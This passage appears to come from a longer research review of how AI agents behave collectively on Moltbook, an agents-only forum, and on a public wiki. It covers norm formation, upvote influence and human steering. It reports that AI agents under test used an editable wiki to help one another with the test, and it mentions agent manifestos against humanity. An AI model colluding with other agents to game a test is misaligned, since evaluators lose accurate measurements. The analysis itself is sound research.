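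Riedl and Rosas also warn that synergy in recorded behaviour is not evidence about causes without an intervention. Intervening in the number game would be easy because the agents affect one another only through the words "too high" and "too low". A researcher could replay the feedback from one group's game to agents in another. Each agent would keep its persona and habits but could no longer respond to its partners, so any synergy that remained could not come from coordination among them.

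## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

The researcher could see everything that passed between the agents in Riedl's number game, but nobody can do that for agents on the open internet. The best-studied group of such agents is on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote in its topic communities, called "submolts", while people watch.

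The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language model working in the background on its owner's computer. According to Techzine, OpenClaw can connect models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to the site. Owners can describe a personality for their agent in a file. To join Moltbook, an agent installs a set of instructions that tell it to regularly fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and carry it out. At each check-in, the agent looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next one (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*). Agents checked in every few hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February.

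Moltbook soon reported 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that only about 17,000 people controlled them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by 6 October. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents were joining in. Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Moltbook's team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

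Researchers have interpreted the activity very differently. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents adopt and enforce community norms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found no sign that agents influence one another's later posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues think Moltbook has the form of a social network but does not function as one. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) attributes the network's most famous episodes mainly to people. The studies' samples overlap, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

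| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January to 6 October | 4.19 million | 19.6 million | 184,909 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1.31 million | 6.7 million | about 120,000 |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 1.04 million | 3.2 million | 148,335 |
| Li and colleagues | launch to 8 February | 290,251 | 1.84 million | 38,830 who posted |
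| Ning Li | 14 days from launch | 226,938 | 447,043 | 55,932 |

### Resemblance to human forums

De Marzo and colleagues found that attention on Moltbook is heavy-tailed, meaning that most posts attract very little and a few attract enormous amounts. Community sizes are also heavy-tailed. A post's relative growth in comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age, as on Twitter.

On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it has only about six times as many, as average upvotes rise with the number of comments to the power 0.79. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that upvoting was not a step in the checklist until about 1 March. That could explain why votes are scarce, but a general reluctance to vote would reduce upvotes by the same proportion in short and long discussions, leaving the exponent at 1. The exponent has also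 stayed below 1 in the months since the checklist changed, and the reason is still unknown.

The studies' figures on replies to comments are not directly comparable. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no replies to comments in 85.6% of threads. De Marzo and colleagues found none in only 13.2% of discussions, but they counted only discussions with at least 25 comments, whereas at least half of Zerhoudi and colleagues' threads had no more than two commenters. Zerhoudi and colleagues also missed some nested replies, and their data end about a week after a new checklist made answering comments on one's own posts the top priority. Even in the longer discussions, the typical chain of replies is only three levels deep.

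Claims about leading agents also depend on the method used. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) pooled 1.54 million comments into one network and found a tightly connected core of 0.9% of agents. Li and colleagues built a separate network for each day and found that the most influential agents kept changing. Both findings can be right, because an agent that is prominent for two days and then disappears can still stand out in the pooled network.

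Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that the interaction serves no social function, mainly because agents rarely answer one another. They report that 91.4% of agents who post never comment under their own posts, and that a program trained to recognise arguments found no argumentative link between 64.6% of comments and the posts above them. When one agent comments on another's post, the other reciprocates in 3.3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

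That last figure is low by human standards but roughly 400 times higher than chance would produce. About 120,000 agents could form some 14.6 billion one-way pairs, of which 1.15 million occurred. If these had been distributed at random, about 0.008% would have been mutual. Accounts that comment on almost everybody would produce some of this excess without any relationship, and a better baseline would allow for them.

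### Norms, rewards and influence

To find norms, Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities. They then used a language model to judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear convention. In 130 communities, at least one group did.

Feng and colleagues checked the judge using posts that trade a token called mbc-20. These posts contain a fixed piece of code, so a simple search can find them, and the judge's labels agreed with the search almost perfectly. This confirms that the judge can recognise a template. It doesn't confirm that agents learned the template from one another, because programs running the same script could have written the posts without reading anything. Token posts made up 57% of the whole sample, with 356,389 on 9 February alone.

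The complaints about these posts are better evidence of interaction. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the token, and 305 of them complained, for example that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". The token was native to Moltbook, so the complaints had to come from something that agents or their owners had seen there. The complaints are not enough to show enforcement, because each agent may dislike spam for its own reasons, and complaining may not have changed what the traders did.

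Feng and colleagues also argue that upvotes change agents. They compared what 9,214 agents wrote before and after their most upvoted post, and 71% moved further from their stated personality. Average similarity to that personality fell from 0.345 to 0.256, where 1 is a perfect match. But in a separate analysis, agents drifted from their stated personality during their first week regardless of the votes they received, so splitting their writing at any post might have shown a decline. Repeating the comparison with a randomly chosen post would have tested this.

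Li and colleagues took ten consecutive posts by an agent and tested whether its next ten moved towards the three with the best scores and away from the three with the worst. On average they did not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores as a control. In another test, they compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. The later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than the earlier ones, and random posts from the same day gave much the same result.

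The two papers can both be right about their measurements, since an agent can drift from its stated personality without drifting towards what earned upvotes. Li and colleagues' tests are stronger evidence about influence because they have controls. But the test that uses 20 posts on either side of a comment favours unusually prolific accounts, since the average author wrote only seven or eight posts. It would also miss influence that affects the comment itself but disappears by the next post.

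### What the instructions and the owners explain

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested one shared cause of the agents' behaviour, Moltbook's instruction files, fairly directly. They used archived copies to date six changes to the files and compared behaviour before and after each. On 8 February, Moltbook limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, and average first-day activity fell from 32.9 actions to 4.0. Around 1 March, Moltbook added a checklist instructing agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. In the files, every sample command posted to the community m/general, which held 63% of all posts, although token spam accounted for much of that share.

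Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents obey limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice. This seems broadly right, though a change in who was using the site could also affect a before-and-after comparison. They also conclude that habits that survived all six changes come from the language model. This does not follow, because a habit can also survive if none of the six changes altered the instruction behind it. The new checklist did tell agents to answer comments on their own posts, and the share of threads in which the post's author took part stayed at about 13%, but the data cover only four days after that change.

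Owners are harder to observe than instructions. Ning Li tried to detect their influence from the timing of posts, assuming that software posts at regular intervals and people interrupt it at irregular ones. Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

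This test can easily mistake software for people. Suppose an agent checks in on a perfect schedule and posts each time with probability p. The coefficient for the gaps between its posts is then

√(1 − p)

This is below 0.5 only if p is above ¾. An agent that posts at one check-in in ten scores 0.95, even though nobody has interfered with it. One that writes four posts, a minute apart, every four hours scores about 1.7 and counts as human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues interpreted irregular timing in the opposite way. Among the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their study, 99 had irregular gaps between posts, typically of less than four minutes, which the researchers took as a clear sign of automation.

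Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown that followed a security breach and forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents posting were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents have more attentive owners, but not that the owners dictate their posts. Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction, since an owner can write "promote my token" into the personality file and leave the agent to post on schedule.

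The dramatic posts on Moltbook included claims of consciousness, a religion based on crustaceans and manifestos against humanity. Li traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one followed a suggestion in Moltbook's own files, and the origin of the other was unclear. The timing test is weak, so it is safer to conclude that none of the six had a clearly autonomous origin than that people wrote them.

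### Separating interaction from common causes

Two agents can behave alike because one influences the other, or because something else influences both. On Moltbook the shared causes include the checklist, the owners' wishes and the language model. Only 1.5% of agents name their model, but 89% of those name Claude.

Shared causes can produce patterns that look like norms. Suppose that owners tell 80% of the agents in one community and 20% of those in another to write announcements, and that all the other agents write questions. Two posts from the same community will be of the same kind 68% of the time, and two posts from different communities 32% of the time. Each community would seem to have its own convention, even if no agent had read any posts.

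Agents that share a model will tend to favour the same posts, even if each decides whether to comment without knowing what the others have done. Posts can therefore seem to attract comments because they are already popular. If a post's appeal is the product of many features, such as length and topic, the number of comments will be roughly lognormal, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. De Marzo and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fits the most-discussed posts better than a pure power law does. Length alone makes a large difference. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, about 17% of posts with ten words or fewer drew a response, compared with 85% of those with 500 or more.

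The same doubt applies to what Feng and colleagues call contagious conflict. After a hostile early comment, 25.9% of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Hostility may have spread from comment to comment, or a provocative post may have drawn hostile comments from several agents independently.

The cleanest way to tell these explanations apart is to change only what agents see. Moltbook could hide a post from a random half of its agents. Both halves would have the same mix of models, checklists and owners, so any systematic difference in what they wrote next would have to come from the post. Lev Muchnik and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a human site in 2013 and found that one randomly added upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

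Researchers without control of the site could run copies of the same agents on a private forum and use a replay test like the one that would suit Riedl's number game. Some copies would read one another's live posts, while others would read posts saved from an earlier run. Even a log of what each agent had read would help, but the Moltbook studies rely on public posts, comments and votes, which give little information about what agents read.

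A smaller case comes closer. In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and they began using it to help one another with the test. Each lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reconstructed what 1,201 of these accounts could have seen before they wrote. For pairs of competing wordings, A and B, they modelled the chance that an agent used A as

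P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is the share of A already on the page. The constant μ_A is the chance of writing A on a page that contains only B, so it measures the agents' own habits. If shared habits were the whole explanation, P(A) would be the same whatever the page contained. Instead it rose almost in step with ρ, with a slope between 0.79 and 0.94 depending on the type of wording. Habits mattered most for typography. Agents that saw only "confirmed" on the page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time.

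When the page and recent edits elsewhere favoured different wordings, agents followed the page 72% of the time. The wording therefore became fairly consistent within each page but differed between pages. An equation in which every agent copies the wiki's overall mix of wordings would not predict this pattern, just as the majority-rule equation did not predict the frozen groups on the ring. A simulation in which agents copied the page in front of them reproduced most of the pattern.

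The wiki's agents were not randomly assigned to pages. Agents with the same task tended to use the same pages, so a difference between tasks could look like copying. Task differences are unlikely to explain the choice of arbitrary labels, though, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question.

These agents copied what they could see at the time, whereas Li and colleagues looked for effects on Moltbook many posts later. Language models may be easy to influence while they can see a text but hard to change in a lasting way. Researchers disagree on whether Moltbook's agents could retain any influence at all, as Li and colleagues list them as having memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say they keep none between sessions.

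### Capabilities and goals that the members lack

In the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond and colleagues warn that a collective of AI agents may acquire capabilities or goals that its members lack. Collective capabilities and collective goals both need definitions precise enough that evidence could show a group does not have them.

A group has an emergent capability if it can complete a task that no member could complete alone, even with the same tools and as much working time as the whole group used. Writing four million posts does not qualify, because one agent could do it given that much time. A group has an emergent goal if it steers towards an outcome that no member is pursuing, and finds another route when the usual one is blocked. Without that last condition, every stable fixed point would count as a goal. In Schelling's segregation model, for example,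 residents segregate again after a disturbance, but they would not look for another way to segregate if moving were banned.

None of the Moltbook studies gave the population a task that a single agent could not do. Li and colleagues came closest, with 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 drew any comments, and only one drew references to real accounts or posts. This is evidence against a shared memory on Moltbook, but it shows little about groups of agents with a common task.

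The agents on the wiki had a modest emergent capability. Those that had reached a later question wrote it down with their answer, so that agents still on an earlier question could prepare. An agent working alone could not have known the later questions in advance. It is unclear from the edits whether this raised any agent's score.

Token trading is the closest thing to a collective goal on Moltbook. On 14 February, the site's instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion from m/general, and daily posts of that kind fell by 83%. After 25 February, when Moltbook introduced a puzzle to verify agents and relaxed its rules on following others, the share of such posts in m/general rose from 15% to 53%. This recovery could come from a group pursuing a shared goal, or from many separate agents whose owners had each told them to trade tokens, in which case the agents' individual goals would be enough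 to explain it.

The manifestos against humanity at least describe a goal. But even if an agent wrote one without human help, it would be evidence only of what that agent produced, and none of these studies found the population acting on a manifesto. To show that a collective had a goal of its own, researchers would need to know what instructions each agent had received from its owner and checklist, find an outcome that none of those instructions explained, and then try to prevent that outcome.
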